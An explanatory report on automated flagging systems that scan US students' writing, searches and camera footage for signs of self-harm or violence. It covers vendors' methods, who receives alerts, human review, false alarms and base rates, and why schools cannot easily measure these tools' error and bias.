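# Automated flagging systems in schools: why staff cannot see how they work, and what checking them for error and bias would take

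## What school flagging systems do and who receives their alerts

School flagging systems are programs that scan what students write, what they look up online or how they appear on camera, and pick out possible signs of danger, mainly self-harm, violence and weapons. For each item it picks out, the system sends an alert to a person who must decide what to do about it. Private companies, called vendors, run these systems and sell them to school districts. The software is common in the United States. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington group that campaigns on digital rights, surveyed teachers in the summer of 2025. Its report, *Hand in Hand*, found that 89% of teachers in grades 6 to 12 say their school monitors students' online activity. That figure somewhat overstates how common flagging is, because the question also covered software that only lets a teacher watch students'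 screens during a lesson.

A case from Delaware shows how an alert usually works. An elementary school pupil in the Colonial School District, near Wilmington, searched for "how to die" on a school laptop. GoGuardian Beacon, a product that scans activity on school-issued devices, flagged the phrase, and the school's counselor, Meghan Feby, got a phone call. Feby said in the Bend Bulletin's *Computer programs monitor students’ every word in the name of safety* (2024) that the pupil wanted information, showed no distress and was in no danger. She said most alerts come by email and a phone call means very high risk, so the system had apparently put this search in its top tier. After an alert, she decides whether to see the student or call the family.

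Feby has received other alerts about song lyrics and something related to anime. About a third of the students at her school come from homes where English is not the first language, and they often use a worrying English phrase without meaning it. She still wants the software. She said she was "really happy that they came to us" in some situations, because staff could step in.

### Four kinds of tool

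The products differ mainly in what they scan. Gaggle, a company in Bloomington, Illinois, is the best-known scanner of messages and documents. It scans the files, emails and class assignments that students keep on school accounts. Herold (2019), in *Schools Are Deploying Massive Digital Surveillance Systems. The Results Are Alarming*, reported that it covered nearly 5 million American students that year. Because Gaggle works through the account, it scans an essay saved at home just as it scans an email sent from the classroom.

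GoGuardian Beacon and products from Lightspeed Systems and Securly scan students' web searches and the pages they visit. Most vendors now sell this web scanning together with document scanning. Unlike the web filters that federal law requires in most schools, which stop pages from loading, a flagging system links a search to a named student and alerts an adult.

Vendors such as Omnilert and ZeroEyes sell gun detection software that searches security-camera video for the shape of a firearm. In a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 36% of teachers said their school uses a weapons detection system. The question was about catching people who try to enter with a weapon, so the figure presumably includes walk-through scanners as well as cameras.

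The last kind of system assigns a risk score to a student rather than to a single message or image. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) found four vendors (Ativion, Bark, Linewize and Securly) that advertise "wellness" or "risk" scores for individual students, with charts that let administrators compare students, classrooms and grades. In a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, one teacher in five said their school or district analyzes student data to predict who is more likely to commit a crime or an act of violence. In the group's 2023 survey, 36% said so, but in response to a broader question that included self-harm, so the two figures do not show a decline.

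### From public posts to private files

Schools began by monitoring public social media posts. *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents’ Social Media Activity* (Burke, Triplett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Glendale district in California hired a firm called Geo Listening in September 2013 to follow the posts of 13,000 middle and high school students. Purchase records cited in the paper show that six districts bought such services in 2013 and 63 did in 2018, when the scanning covered more than 3 million students.

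The shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018 gave the vendors their strongest argument. The gunman had posted pictures of weapons on Instagram, searched the web for phrases about killing people, and allegedly used school computers to look up how to build a nail bomb. All of this could have been read beforehand, but the argument relies on hindsight. Investigators who already know the gunman's name can find this evidence, whereas software has to pick it out from everyone else's posts and searches.

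In 2018, Social Sentinel was a leading vendor of social-media scanning. Its software scanned public posts by anyone, including adults. In December of that year, it flagged a tweet in which a 31-year-old comic book artist in Texas told her cats "I would die for you". Herold found that the alert went to the Brazosport school district's superintendent, police chief, director of student services and director of guidance.

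Vendors then moved toward accounts that schools control, where every item is linked to a named student. Securly, for example, started in 2013 with a web filter, added an analysis of students' social media posts a year later, extended it to school email in 2016, and began looking for signs of violence across all of these in 2017. Use surged when the pandemic sent students home with school laptops. By 2024 Geo Listening had closed. Of the 14 vendors that O'Daffer and her coauthors studied, half still offered social-media scanning and 12 scanned students' private communications.

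### What the vendors advertise

That count comes from the first systematic look at the industry. O'Daffer and colleagues searched a database of government purchases and an index of education technology for companies that might monitor students, then checked the result against ten years of news stories and their own interviews with school administrators, parents and adolescents. They started with 169 companies and dropped 148 that did not monitor social media, private communications or browsing, four that did not tie alerts to individual students, and three that had gone out of business. Two coders separately reviewed the websites of the remaining 14, as they stood between February and June 2024, and resolved every disagreement through discussion.

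All 14 companies use some automated method to produce alerts. Ten (71%) say the method is AI. The other four, including GoGuardian, do not explain their method. GoGuardian's chief executive says that about half of American public schools have installed its products. Six companies (43%) advertise a team of people who review what the software flags. Twelve (86%) offer monitoring around the clock, wherever the student is. Five monitor at least some activity on computers, tablets or phones that students own. Only Bark publishes a price.

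These claims come from marketing pages, as the researchers acknowledge, and in places the pages may not reflect practice. The study lists Gaggle and Securly among the companies without human review. Yet Herold described Gaggle employees reading the most serious items before anyone at the school was told, and Securly offering schools optional round-the-clock human review. Either both companies stopped providing human review between 2019 and 2024, or their websites did not mention it. The 43% is best taken as the share of companies that advertise human review.

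The figure for round-the-clock monitoring may overstate its use, because schools don't always switch on everything a vendor offers. Among teachers whose schools monitor students, 39% told the Center for Democracy & Technology in 2025 that monitoring continues outside school hours, and 50% said it runs only while school is in session. Some of those teachers may not know when the monitoring runs.

### Who receives an alert

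Alerts follow no standard route. In Feby's school they go straight to the counselor. At Gaggle, according to Herold, company reviewers decided whether to notify district officials in charge of safety, technology or student services, and those officials decided case by case whether to tell the principal. A longer chain gives more people a chance to stop a false alarm, but the adults who know the student are the last to hear about the alert, if they hear at all.

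Police can enter at several points. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Out of Step* (2025), drawing on a survey from the summer of 2024, asked teachers at monitoring schools who gets the alerts that arise after hours. Teachers could tick more than one answer:

- another member of the school's or district's staff: 48%
- someone in public safety, such as the local police: 23%, nine points fewer than a year before
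- the teachers themselves: 21%
- an outside body such as a health or social service agency: 6%
- not sure: 27%

Two vendors, Gaggle and Netsweeper, also say on their websites that they contact law enforcement themselves after hours "as needed". The police may then learn of an alert before anyone at the school does.

Camera alerts leave staff the least time to check them. Brookings' *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* describes one that a school resource officer, a police officer who works in a school, reviewed and correctly judged to be no threat. The review did not protect Taki Allen, who was 16, because the principal had meanwhile acted on the same alert and called the police without waiting. Police pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him.

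Only about a fifth of classroom teachers say they receive after-hours alerts, but teachers work with the students afterwards and see the results. The Center for Democracy & Technology found that in the 2023–24 school year, 49% of teachers at schools that use monitoring knew of a student who got in trouble over something it had picked up. It also found that 24% knew of a student whom the police had contacted, down from 38% the year before. These figures count teachers who knew of at least one case, so they don't measure how many students were affected or how often the alerts were right.

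Teachers learn little about the software. The newest figures on training specifically for monitoring are in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Off Task* (2023). At schools that monitor, 69% of teachers said they had to take some training on it. Fewer had learned what kinds of content the system scans and why (44%), which key words or topics set off an alert (40%), how to protect a student's privacy when responding (37%), or how to use the system at all (36%). Nine in ten said the school had a process for acting when monitoring detects rule-breaking; 59% said that the school had shared it with them and that they understood it.

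The 2025 survey did not repeat those questions. It covered AI training in general. In it, 17% of teachers had received guidance on how to check an AI system, and 14% on what to do when one seems to give wrong or biased results. The survey's example of checking was reviewing grades assigned by an AI, so probably very little of this training concerned alerts. More importantly, the surveys cover teachers, but counselors, principals and district safety staff most often have to judge alerts, and little is known about how well they have been trained.

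### The vocabulary of error

A flagging system computes a risk score for each item or student, a number that expresses how likely danger is, and sends an alert when the score passes a set level, called the threshold. An alert about a student or event that posed no danger is a false alarm. A real danger that produces no alert is a missed case. Lowering the threshold turns some missed cases into alerts but also causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the scores perfectly separate real dangers from everything else.

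School records often use the looser category of "nonissue" for an alert that staff judged to need no action. The Delaware search was both a nonissue and a false alarm. But an alert can be a nonissue without being a false alarm, for instance when a student in real distress persuades a busy assistant principal that the message was a joke.

The remaining terms are proportions, illustrated here with an invented school of 2,000 students, 20 of whom are in danger at some point in the year. The system flags 16 of those 20 students and 99 of the other 1,980, which makes 115 alerts if each flagged student sets off only one.

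| Term | Meaning | In the invented school |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all students in danger, before any flagging | 20 of 2,000 = 1% |
| Recall | Share of real dangers that produce an alert | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of students not in danger whom the system flags all the same | 99 of 1,980 = 5% |
| Precision | Share of alerts that point to real danger | 16 of 115 = 14% |

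The last two rows describe the same 99 students but give very different impressions of the system. A vendor could truthfully advertise that it leaves 95% of safe students alone, while the counselor who answers the alerts would find that six in seven are false alarms. The difference comes from the base rate. Safe students outnumber those in danger by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them can produce more false alerts than correct ones. If 200 of the 2,000 students were in danger, a system with the same recall and false-alarm rate would send 160 correct alerts and 90 false ones, for a precision of 64%. A precision figure from one school therefore does not apply to another where the danger is rarer or more common.

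### Three sources of opacity

A counselor who wanted these numbers for her own school, or the reason for one alert, would have trouble getting them because of the system's opacity, meaning that the people who use it cannot see how it works. *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguishes three sources of opacity, all of which occur in schools.

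Staff cannot see how these systems work partly because a company may keep its methods secret from competitors, or from people who would use the knowledge to evade the system. Sergeant Laboratories, one of the 14 vendors, had almost nothing about its service on its website and declined to give O'Daffer and colleagues more information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had to request records to learn what the software flags. According to the Bend Bulletin, the foundation reported that GoGuardian had flagged a Bible verse containing the word "naked", and that both GoGuardian and Gaggle removed LGBTQ+ terms from their keyword lists after its first request. Vendors have a point about evasion, since a student who knows the list can avoid the words on it, but students guess at the list anyway. In Temple, Texas, a student who was worried about a classmate described the worry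 in a Google document, then typed every bad word that came to mind so that an adult would be sure to see it.

Disclosure would not help much with Burrell's next source of opacity, the lack of technical training. Reading code and interpreting a model's output are both specialist skills. Suppose GoGuardian had told Feby that the search scored 0.91 against a threshold of 0.85 (the numbers are invented). She would still need to know that 0.91 need not mean a 91% chance that the child is in danger, and how many earlier searches with similar scores had come from children in danger. Few school staff have had reason to learn how to interpret such scores. A district can train its staff or hire someone who has the skill.

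Complexity is the hardest of the three to overcome, because it affects specialists too. Some flagging systems don't have this problem. If a keyword list contains "how to die", anyone can see why a search for that phrase triggered an alert. A machine-learning model instead calculates its score from a very large number of internal values, which it learns from examples. Burrell used a spam filter and a program that recognizes handwritten digits to show how poorly such calculations match the reasons a person would give. Similarly, the engineers of a gun detector on a school camera could print out every number behind an alert and still be unable to explain why the object in a student's hand counted as a gun. They could, however, run the detector on thousands of pictures whose contents they already know and count how often it is wrong.

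## How a student's words or image become an alert

Most flagging systems produce alerts in roughly the same way. The software captures text or images, filters out what the school or vendor has set it to ignore, scores the rest and compares each score with a threshold. Some vendors then have their own staff review the items that crossed the threshold. The system sends the remaining items to someone at the school as alerts. Some information is lost at every step, and the person who receives the alert usually can't recover it.

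### Capture and filtering

GoGuardian Beacon, which flagged the Delaware search, covers search queries, web pages, Gmail and Outlook, popular AI chat sites and other web apps, according to a June 2026 GoGuardian guide. Gaggle scans documents and email on school accounts, as well as calendar entries and chats. It can also follow what students do in a browser, according to Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center*.

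The software scans more than students tend to expect. Natasha Torkzaban, then a student at Lawrence High School in Kansas, edited a friend's college essay while logged in to her school account. The essay was in the friend's personal Google account, but Gaggle scanned it and flagged the words "mental health", as she recounted in The Washington Post's *AI safety tool sparks student backlash after flagging art as porn* (2025). Deleted text can also trigger an alert. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes two students in Florida who typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it. Lightspeed Alert, a rival product, had already picked it up. Gaggle gives an example of an alert about a message that a student typed into an AI chat and never sent. Anyone judging such an alert would want to know whether the student sent the words, because people often type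 things they then decide not to send.

Students' conversations with chatbots are the newest material that monitoring systems scan. Bloomberg Law's *Monitoring Students’ AI Chats Is a Booming Business* (2025) describes vendors warning schools that chatbots could endanger students and selling AI tools to monitor the conversations. Education Week (2026) reported that Securly scanned nearly 1.2 million exchanges between students and AI tools and flagged more than 24,000, or about 2%. In one case, a student searched for the main nerve in the forearm and for what carries blood near the wrist, then asked an AI tool how to commit suicide. Securly revealed the student's identity to the district. The question to the AI tool was alarming by itself, but either search could have been biology homework. A system that scores each item separately might well have passed over both searches, while a person reading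 all three items would see the connection at once.

Filtering excludes whole classes of activity from alerts. Schools using Beacon choose which categories of risk trigger alerts. GoGuardian has also decided not to send alerts when a student seems to be researching suicide, or looking for help, on a .edu or .gov website. This sensibly avoids alerts about homework, but a counselor also won't hear about a student in real trouble who is reading a government health page, unless the activity falls into a more serious category.

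### Three ways to score

GoGuardian has sold three kinds of flagging that work differently. Two of them, Flagged Activity and Smart Alerts, mainly flag inappropriate web pages rather than students in danger, but they show the methods clearly. The description below comes from GoGuardian's help pages and from 2022 and 2023 school records that Maass, Barnett and Kelley collected for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *GoGuardian*.

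| | Flagged Activity | Smart Alerts | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring method | Matches words in a page's code against a list | Estimates from a page's text how likely it is to be explicit | Compares activity with patterns learned from labelled examples |
| When it alerts | At one match or more | At 50% confidence or more | At a sensitivity level that the school sets |
| What staff can see of the cause | The matching words and how often they occur | The pages the student visited before and after | The risk category, relevant content and screenshots |

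Flagged Activity works by matching keywords. A web page arrives as code, and the browser displays only part of it. The rest can include the titles of other articles, the names of image files and old comments. Flagged Activity searches all the code, so it can flag a student for words that never appeared on the screen. It flagged a shop's pig food page because the code contained "butt" and "fecal". GoGuardian itself has written that the method creates "unnecessary and often times innocuous noise". But staff can see the matching word, and can often tell in seconds that an alert is a false alarm.

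Smart Alerts replaced the list with a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, here "explicit" and "not explicit". The 50% cut-off would ensure that at least half of the alerts are right only if the scores were calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the pages scored at 70% really are explicit, and likewise for other scores. Nothing guarantees this, and the pages that passed the cut-off included a full-screen online calculator.

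Even with perfectly calibrated scores, setting the threshold at 50% is a value judgment. If a missed case does *m* units of harm, a false alarm does *f* units, and the probability of danger is *p*, then staying silent does *p* × *m* units of harm on average and sending an alert does (1 − *p*) × *f*. The alert is worth sending when *p* is greater than *f* / (*f* + *m*), so a threshold of 50% is right only if a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad. If missing a suicidal student is 99 times worse than bothering a safe one, the threshold should be 1%, and most alerts near it will be false. A school might reasonably want that. But the vendor chose the threshold for Smart Alerts, and although schools using Beacon pick a "sensitivity level", GoGuardian's setup instructions don't give the score that each level stands for.

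The threshold also discards the score's detail. Pages at 51% and 99% both count as explicit, while a page at 49% produces no alert. Securly used to show some of this detail by giving each alert a confidence score from 1 to 5, and staff could choose to receive only alerts above a certain score. When Securly began giving each student an overall rating, it dropped the confidence scores, saying they were no longer necessary.

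Beacon doesn't simply return a yes or no. GoGuardian's *About Beacon* calls it a multi-class classifier, which means that it chooses among several categories. GoGuardian's *Alert Phases* lists five:

- Active Planning: the student may be planning self-harm.
- Suicide Ideation: the student may be expressing suicidal thoughts, for instance by writing "I want to die".
- Self Harm: the student may want to injure themselves, for instance by cutting.
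- Help & Support: the student may be looking for a hotline or a support forum, perhaps for a friend.
- Suicide Research: the student may be looking up general information, perhaps for class.

The categories can be hard to tell apart. A search for how much of a drug causes an overdose could belong to Active Planning or to Suicide Research. If a model gave Active Planning a probability of 40% and Suicide Research 35% (invented figures), the alert would normally show only Active Planning, and a counselor would not know that the other category had scored almost as high. Beacon once assigned a student's activity to Active Planning after the student looked up the crossword clue "Western Necktie" and the puzzle site suggested "noose".

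### Who decides what counts as danger

GoGuardian built Beacon through supervised learning, in which people label examples of online activity and the software adjusts its internal values until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The software then applies what it has learned to unlabelled activity. According to GoGuardian, the labellers had experience in recognizing and responding to mental health risks. The company's description leaves out how many labellers there were, what instructions they had, how often they disagreed, and whether they knew what later happened to the students.

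That last point matters most because a labeller who sees only a search can judge only whether it *looks* dangerous. The model therefore learns to reproduce an experienced reader's impression. This is probably much better than a list of words. But if the labellers mistake teenage slang for a threat, the model will learn the same mistake, and a test on further examples from the same labellers would count it as correct.

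Developers can instead label training examples by what happened to the people who wrote them. In *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk*, Adrian, Coifman and colleagues (2020) tried out a prototype called Quinn Therapeutic with school staff. Its developers had trained the model on social media posts from people who reported having attempted suicide and people who didn't. Using posts from the month before an attempt, the model reached an area under the curve of 0.89, which means that, given one random person from each group, it scores the person who attempted suicide higher 89% of the time.

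Labels based on outcomes also have problems, because suicide attempts are rare, people may not report them, and many students who badly need help never make one. The 0.89 also came from comparing people who had attempted suicide with mentally healthy controls, which is easier than picking out one student in a school full of stressed, joking and grieving teenagers. So Beacon's labels, which instead mark whether an adult should take a look, aren't obviously the wrong choice.

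Some vendors defend that standard. Lightspeed Systems' *Lightspeed’s response to AP’s coverage of school safety tech* argues that an alert about a joke or a song lyric is not a false positive but "a system doing its job". This is partly right, since nobody can know that a remark was a joke until someone has checked. But the definition greatly affects the figures a vendor can advertise. Suppose that of 100 alerts, 90 contain language that a sensible adult would want to look at and 15 come from students in danger. The software is then 90% precise by Lightspeed's standard, but 15% precise if only real danger counts.

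### Scoring without keywords

Vendors increasingly advertise software that picks up meaning as well as words. Gaggle says it develops all its models itself and that they detect subtle signs of concern in text without obvious keywords. Lightspeed Systems now scores emojis together with the surrounding text, so a rope emoji followed by "myself" can count as a sign of self-harm.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could do this work. The vendor would give it a passage and written instructions, and it would return a category or a score. But the vendors' descriptions are too vague to show whether they use one. Gaggle writes only of "machine learning models", and Gizmodo's *Monitoring Students' Chatbot Conversations Is Big Business Now* describes the typical chatbot scanner as using "natural language" processing, a term that covers many methods developed over decades.

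It would be worth a school asking which type of model its flagging system uses. With a large language model, written instructions would partly replace labellers in defining danger, and a district could in principle read them. With an ordinary trained model, the definition is spread over thousands of labelled examples that the district is unlikely ever to see. With either type, staff can't point to the word that triggered an alert, as they can with keyword matching.

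### The vendor's reviewers

Before an alert reaches a school, a person at the vendor may review it, depending on the product and the price. GoGuardian's reviewers handle only Active Planning alerts, and only for schools that have switched on its round-the-clock service. Securly sells human review as an option called On-Call. Blocksi's *AI Flagged Issues* offers it to schools with a premium account, while schools on the standard plan must check the raw flags themselves.

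Gaggle makes human review its main selling point. It says a reviewer reads each item the software flags, along with the surrounding text, and dismisses false positives. Anything that suggests a threat or a mental health problem goes to a second reviewer, who decides its category and urgency. Gaggle's *K-12 Online Safety Management Software* advertises a US-based team and fewer than 1% false positives.

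In *The Human Side of Gaggle*, a post on the company's own blog, Blackwell (2020) describes her work reviewing flagged items. Blackwell, a licensed English teacher, usually received a short excerpt of a student's writing. She checked whether the system had flagged the student before, looked up slang and asked colleagues. A lot often remained unclear, because a joke can look like a threat when the reviewer can't see the student's face or hear their voice. She didn't know the students, so she saw it as her job to pass unclear items on to people who did.

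Two years later, eight former workers gave a much less flattering account in interviews for *Meet the gatekeepers of students' private lives* (Keierleber, 2022). Gaggle used as many as 600 contractors at a time for the first look, and only about two dozen employees. The contractors earned $10 an hour. None of those interviewed had experience in school safety or mental health, and they described their training as a slideshow and an online quiz. They were under pressure to review 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds, and one of them, Megan Waskiewicz, admitted to "sort of half-assing it".

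Eight people out of hundreds may not be typical, and those with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. Several of the eight also believed the work had protected children. But Gaggle confirmed much of what they said. Its chief executive, Jeff Patterson, acknowledged that the company did not interview contractors before they started work. He rejected the complaint about time, saying that some people do not make decisions quickly and may not be right for the job. A spokeswoman said the first look "doesn't really need training", because contractors pass on anything doubtful. The pay and quotas may have changed since 2022, but the students suing the Lawrence district still allege that outside contractors do the reviewing.

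The spokeswoman's argument depends on contractors passing on every doubtful item. If the first reviewer wrongly dismisses an item as harmless, it never reaches the second reviewer or the school, and nobody there knows it existed. Managers could also overrule employees. Molly McElligott, who worked on Gaggle's safety team in 2021, said a manager called her overdramatic when she raised a possible inappropriate relationship between a child and an adult.

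Gaggle's reviewers dismiss most of what its software flags. The company's *Unlocking Student Safety* reports that they pass on under 3% of flagged items. For the 2020–21 school year, Gaggle said that about 0.0036% of everything it scanned was an incident worth reporting. Ignoring that the two figures come from different years, the software flags at least 1,200 of every million items scanned, and the school is alerted to about 36. Figures from Lawrence suggest a similar alert rate. Yona's *Gag-gling Their Freedom of Speech?* reports that Gaggle scanned more than 11 million items there in four months. The district received about 1,200 alerts in ten months, or roughly 44 per million items if scanning continued at the same pace.

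Most of those dismissals are surely right, and they save schools a lot of pointless work. The former moderators said the software kept flagging essays on *To Kill a Mockingbird*. But a school that wanted to know how many real dangers the reviewers had dismissed would have to check within 30 days, after which Gaggle deletes data that it doesn't class as an incident.

### What staff find when they open an alert

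Routing determines who sees an alert and how quickly. GoGuardian lets a district set rules by severity, school and time of day, so a low-severity alert can go to a counselor by email while a severe one goes to the counselor and the principal by text. If the first contact doesn't respond, the system can try the next. Schools must accept notifications for Active Planning but can switch them off for the other four phases. Gaggle emails the district about ordinary concerns and phones about urgent ones. If three attempts fail and a child's life seems to be in danger, Gaggle asks the police for a wellness check. The company says this happens in about 0.41% of incidents. It also says it scanned about 10 billion items in a year, which by its own percentages would mean roughly 1,500 police visits.

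These rules affect how recipients see an alert before they read it. Someone who gets a phone call at night already knows that the system or a reviewer rated the case as serious, but not how close it came to being sent by email instead.

For Beacon, GoGuardian published a full list of what an alert contains in July 2026:

- the date and time
- the student's name and email address
- contact details for a parent or guardian, if available
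- the risk category
- the web address and the relevant content
- screenshots, if available
- the student's browsing history from 15 minutes before the event to 15 minutes after

Many alerts include less than this. The half hour of browsing is especially useful because it would probably have revealed the crossword puzzle. A counselor who opens the alert can see what the student did and form an opinion about it.

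She can't judge the software from anything on the list. The list doesn't include a score, a threshold, the reason the model chose one phase over another, or an error history, such as how many earlier alerts in the same category turned out to involve a student in danger. GoGuardian's June guide adds a "severity level" assessed by AI, which the July list leaves out. Even a severity level doesn't show how likely an alert is to be true, because an alert can describe something very serious that is very unlikely.

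Vendors could show staff more about each alert. The Quinn Therapeutic dashboard gave staff a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was that someone at risk of suicide had written each post, and showed the posts behind each student's rating. Such details may or may not help people judge better. A record of errors would be even easier to start. Beacon already lets staff mark an alert as reviewed and add notes, and it logs who responded and what they did. If staff also recorded whether the danger was real, the system could show the running total of those results on the next alert.

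### Ratings of individual students

Some products also combine a student's flagged activity into a rating of the student. Securly Aware gives every student it monitors a "Wellness Level". According to Securly, everyone starts at All Clear. Some flagged activity in the past 60 days moves a student to Concerning, and multiple or very severe flags lead to High Risk. Critical means that the software has detected an immediate threat to the student or to others. One phrase, such as "quickest way to die" in a social media post, can move a student straight from All Clear to Critical. The level recovers over time if the software flags nothing more.

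There is a good case for such ratings, because a counselor with hundreds of students may not notice that five mildly worrying messages in a month came from the same child. But adding up flags also adds up errors. Suppose the software wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless items. A student who produces 300 items on school accounts in 60 days has about a one in four chance of collecting a false flag, while a student who produces 3,000 will collect three on average. The second student may look more troubled only from writing more on a school laptop, perhaps because they have no computer at home. Securly says it weighs the severity and frequency of flags, but it doesn't say whether it allows for how much a student writes.

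The time window also affects the score. In June, Lightspeed Systems (2026) launched a report that scores each student on 30 days of activity, weighted by severity, recency and other factors. A single message from 45 days ago could therefore still count against a student at a school that uses Securly, but would have dropped out of the score at a school that uses Lightspeed. Staff can open a student's record in Aware to learn more, but the color on the dashboard combines scanning errors with weights that staff can't inspect.

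When a student's Wellness Level drops, Aware can show the student a pop-up with links to sources of help that the school has chosen, so the student may notice the rating before any adult acts on it.

### The photography class in Lawrence

A school reviewer can make up for a lot of missing information by looking at the flagged item, but administrators in Lawrence could not do this. Within days of the district turning on Gaggle in November 2023, they called in almost an entire class of photography students because Gaggle had flagged their work for nudity, according to The Budget, the high school's student newspaper. A security guard brought one of the students, Opal Morris, to the office. The photos had already disappeared from the students' accounts and the administrators could not see them, so Morris had to describe every picture she had taken.

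When an image appears to show a child in a sexual situation, Gaggle reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, as federal law requires. It tells the district that the image exists but doesn't send it, because schools shouldn't be passing such pictures around. But the rule applies to every image the system classifies this way, including any it misclassifies, so schools are least able to check the most serious accusation Gaggle can make about a photograph.

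Some students worked out which files were missing by comparing their accounts with backups. Morris found that hers was a portrait of two girls in tank tops. The Student Press Law Center's *SPLC Letter to LHS Budget* (2024), which relays the students' account, mentions another picture, of someone lying fully clothed on a couch. The center's lawyers wondered how a student photographer could cover a swim meet if pictures like these were removed.

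It isn't clear whether anyone at Gaggle looked at the photos first. The Budget describes employees reviewing flagged images before the system deletes them, whereas Lurye reported that the deletion was automatic. If the students are right about the pictures, either Gaggle's reviewers confirmed a tank top as nudity or the software deleted schoolwork without human review, and the school had no way of finding out which.

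The students' lawsuit says they pestered administrators for months before the administrators would look at copies the students had saved elsewhere. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence journalism students convince district to reverse course on AI surveillance* (2024) confirms that the students got their images back only after months of pushback. District officials said they later adjusted the software's settings to reduce false alerts. The evidence that cleared the students came from their own devices, so a student who kept everything on the school account would have had no such evidence.

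## What alerts alone cannot tell a school about error

The Lawrence photographers could dispute a mistake because the system had issued an alert. When a system misses a student in danger, there is no alert to check. A school that works only from its alerts can therefore find students who were wrongly flagged, but not those who were wrongly passed over. By following up carefully, staff can determine which flagged students were in danger and so estimate the system's precision. Recall and the false-alarm rate also depend on the students the system never flagged.

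### Two tools with the same precision

Suppose a district is choosing between two flagging systems. It has 10,000 students, 50 of whom are in danger at some point in the year. Each flagged student sets off one alert. All the figures are invented.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 1% |
| Correct alerts | 40 | 20 |
| False alarms | 199 | about 100 |
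| Precision | 17% | 17% |
| Students in danger whom the tool misses | 10 | 30 |

The district would get 239 alerts with Tool A and about 120 with Tool B. If staff investigated every alert perfectly, they would find that one in six was right with either tool. Tool B would probably look like the better purchase, since it creates half the work for the same hit rate. But it also misses three times as many students in danger, and staff could not tell this from the alerts, because the district would receive the same 120 whether Tool B had missed 3 students or 300.

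Switching from Tool B to Tool A would find 20 more students but raise about 100 more false alarms, or five for each additional student found. Many counselors would accept that trade, but they can't consider it if they don't know about the 20 students. The two tools could be the same product set at two thresholds, so a district that asks its vendor to reduce alerts may be moving from A to B without knowing it.

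The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate than recall if danger is rare, because the total number of students is then close to the number who are safe. A district that confirmed 199 false alarms could divide them by all 10,000 students and get 1.99%, which is very close to the true 2%. Even if 2,000 students were in danger, the true rate would only rise to about 2.5%. Recall can't be estimated this way because it depends on the number of students in danger, which the district doesn't know.

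Surveys can give a rough number of students in danger, but it depends heavily on what counts as danger. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* cites a 2023 national survey in which 20% of students had seriously considered suicide and just under 10% had attempted it. At those rates, a district with 10,000 high school students would have 2,000 who had seriously considered suicide and almost 1,000 who had attempted it, so the 50 in the example must be in some narrower and more immediate kind of danger.

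A survey can set an upper limit on a system's recall, which here means the share of students who attempt suicide that it flags. If almost 1,000 students attempt suicide in a year and the system flags 239 students, it can't have found more than about a quarter of them, even if every alert was right. But an anonymous survey can't show which students the system missed. To learn that, someone would have to check a sample of students or items that it did not flag.

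### Why most alerts about a rare danger are false

The two tools have the same precision because an alert from either one is equally strong evidence. The strength of an alert is the recall divided by the false-alarm rate, which statisticians call the positive likelihood ratio. It gives the odds of danger after an alert:

odds after an alert = odds before it × (recall ÷ false-alarm rate)

Before any alert, the odds that a student in this district is in danger are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. An alert from either tool multiplies those odds by 40 (80 ÷ 2 for Tool A, 40 ÷ 1 for Tool B), which raises them to 40 to 199, a probability of about 17%. The student is still probably safe because the odds started so low.

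Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends partly on the base rate, the share of students who are in trouble. A district whose precision rises from one year to the next may therefore have better software, more students in trouble, or both.

Nobody appears to have published this ratio for a school flagging system. The nearest large body of evidence comes from medicine, and it suggests that 40 is generous. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of models that predict suicide or self-harm serious enough for hospital treatment. The studies covered 35 million records and 249,000 suicides and episodes of self-harm. The pooled ratios were between 6.5 and 9.9. Precision was 6% for suicide, at a base rate of 0.7%, and 16% to 17% for self-harm, at a base rate of 2.1%.

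The example's base rate, 0.5%, is lower than either. In the studies that followed groups of patients over time, the self-harm models had a pooled recall of 46% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A tool that did equally well in the example district would correctly flag 23 students, miss 27, and falsely flag about 500, for a precision of about 4%.

Some studies report much better figures because of how they chose their patients. Edgcomb's 2023 study, one of the 53, tested a model on 600 American children treated in emergency departments, 47% of whom had harmed themselves. The model had a recall of 86%, a false-alarm rate of 8% and a precision of 90%. In the example district, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 5%. A vendor that tests its software on a collection of passages, half of them alarming, will get a similarly inflated precision.

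Quinn Therapeutic's model reached an area under the curve of 0.89, but this measure ignores the base rate, so it can also be high when precision is poor. *Can machine learning predict non-suicidal self-injury?* (Wen, Luo and Wang, 2026) found a pooled value of 0.83 for one type of model. Spittal and colleagues found values from 0.69 to 0.93, but still concluded that the models are too inaccurate to screen people or to decide who gets treatment.

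These results may not carry over directly to schools. Most of the models worked from health records and often predicted months ahead, whereas a school's software reacts to something a student has just typed. A goodbye message may well be stronger evidence than any combination of diagnoses. Spittal and colleagues also counted only deaths and hospital-treated self-harm, so a flagged student who had serious suicidal thoughts but never reached a hospital would count as a false alarm. Both points suggest that school software could be more precise than the medical models. But health records include things that a scan of homework and email can easily miss, such as earlier treatment for self-harm. The medical studies were also weak, and the reviewers rated only three of the 53 as having a low risk of bias. The percentages are therefore a better guide to how hard the problem is than to how precise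 Gaggle or Beacon is.

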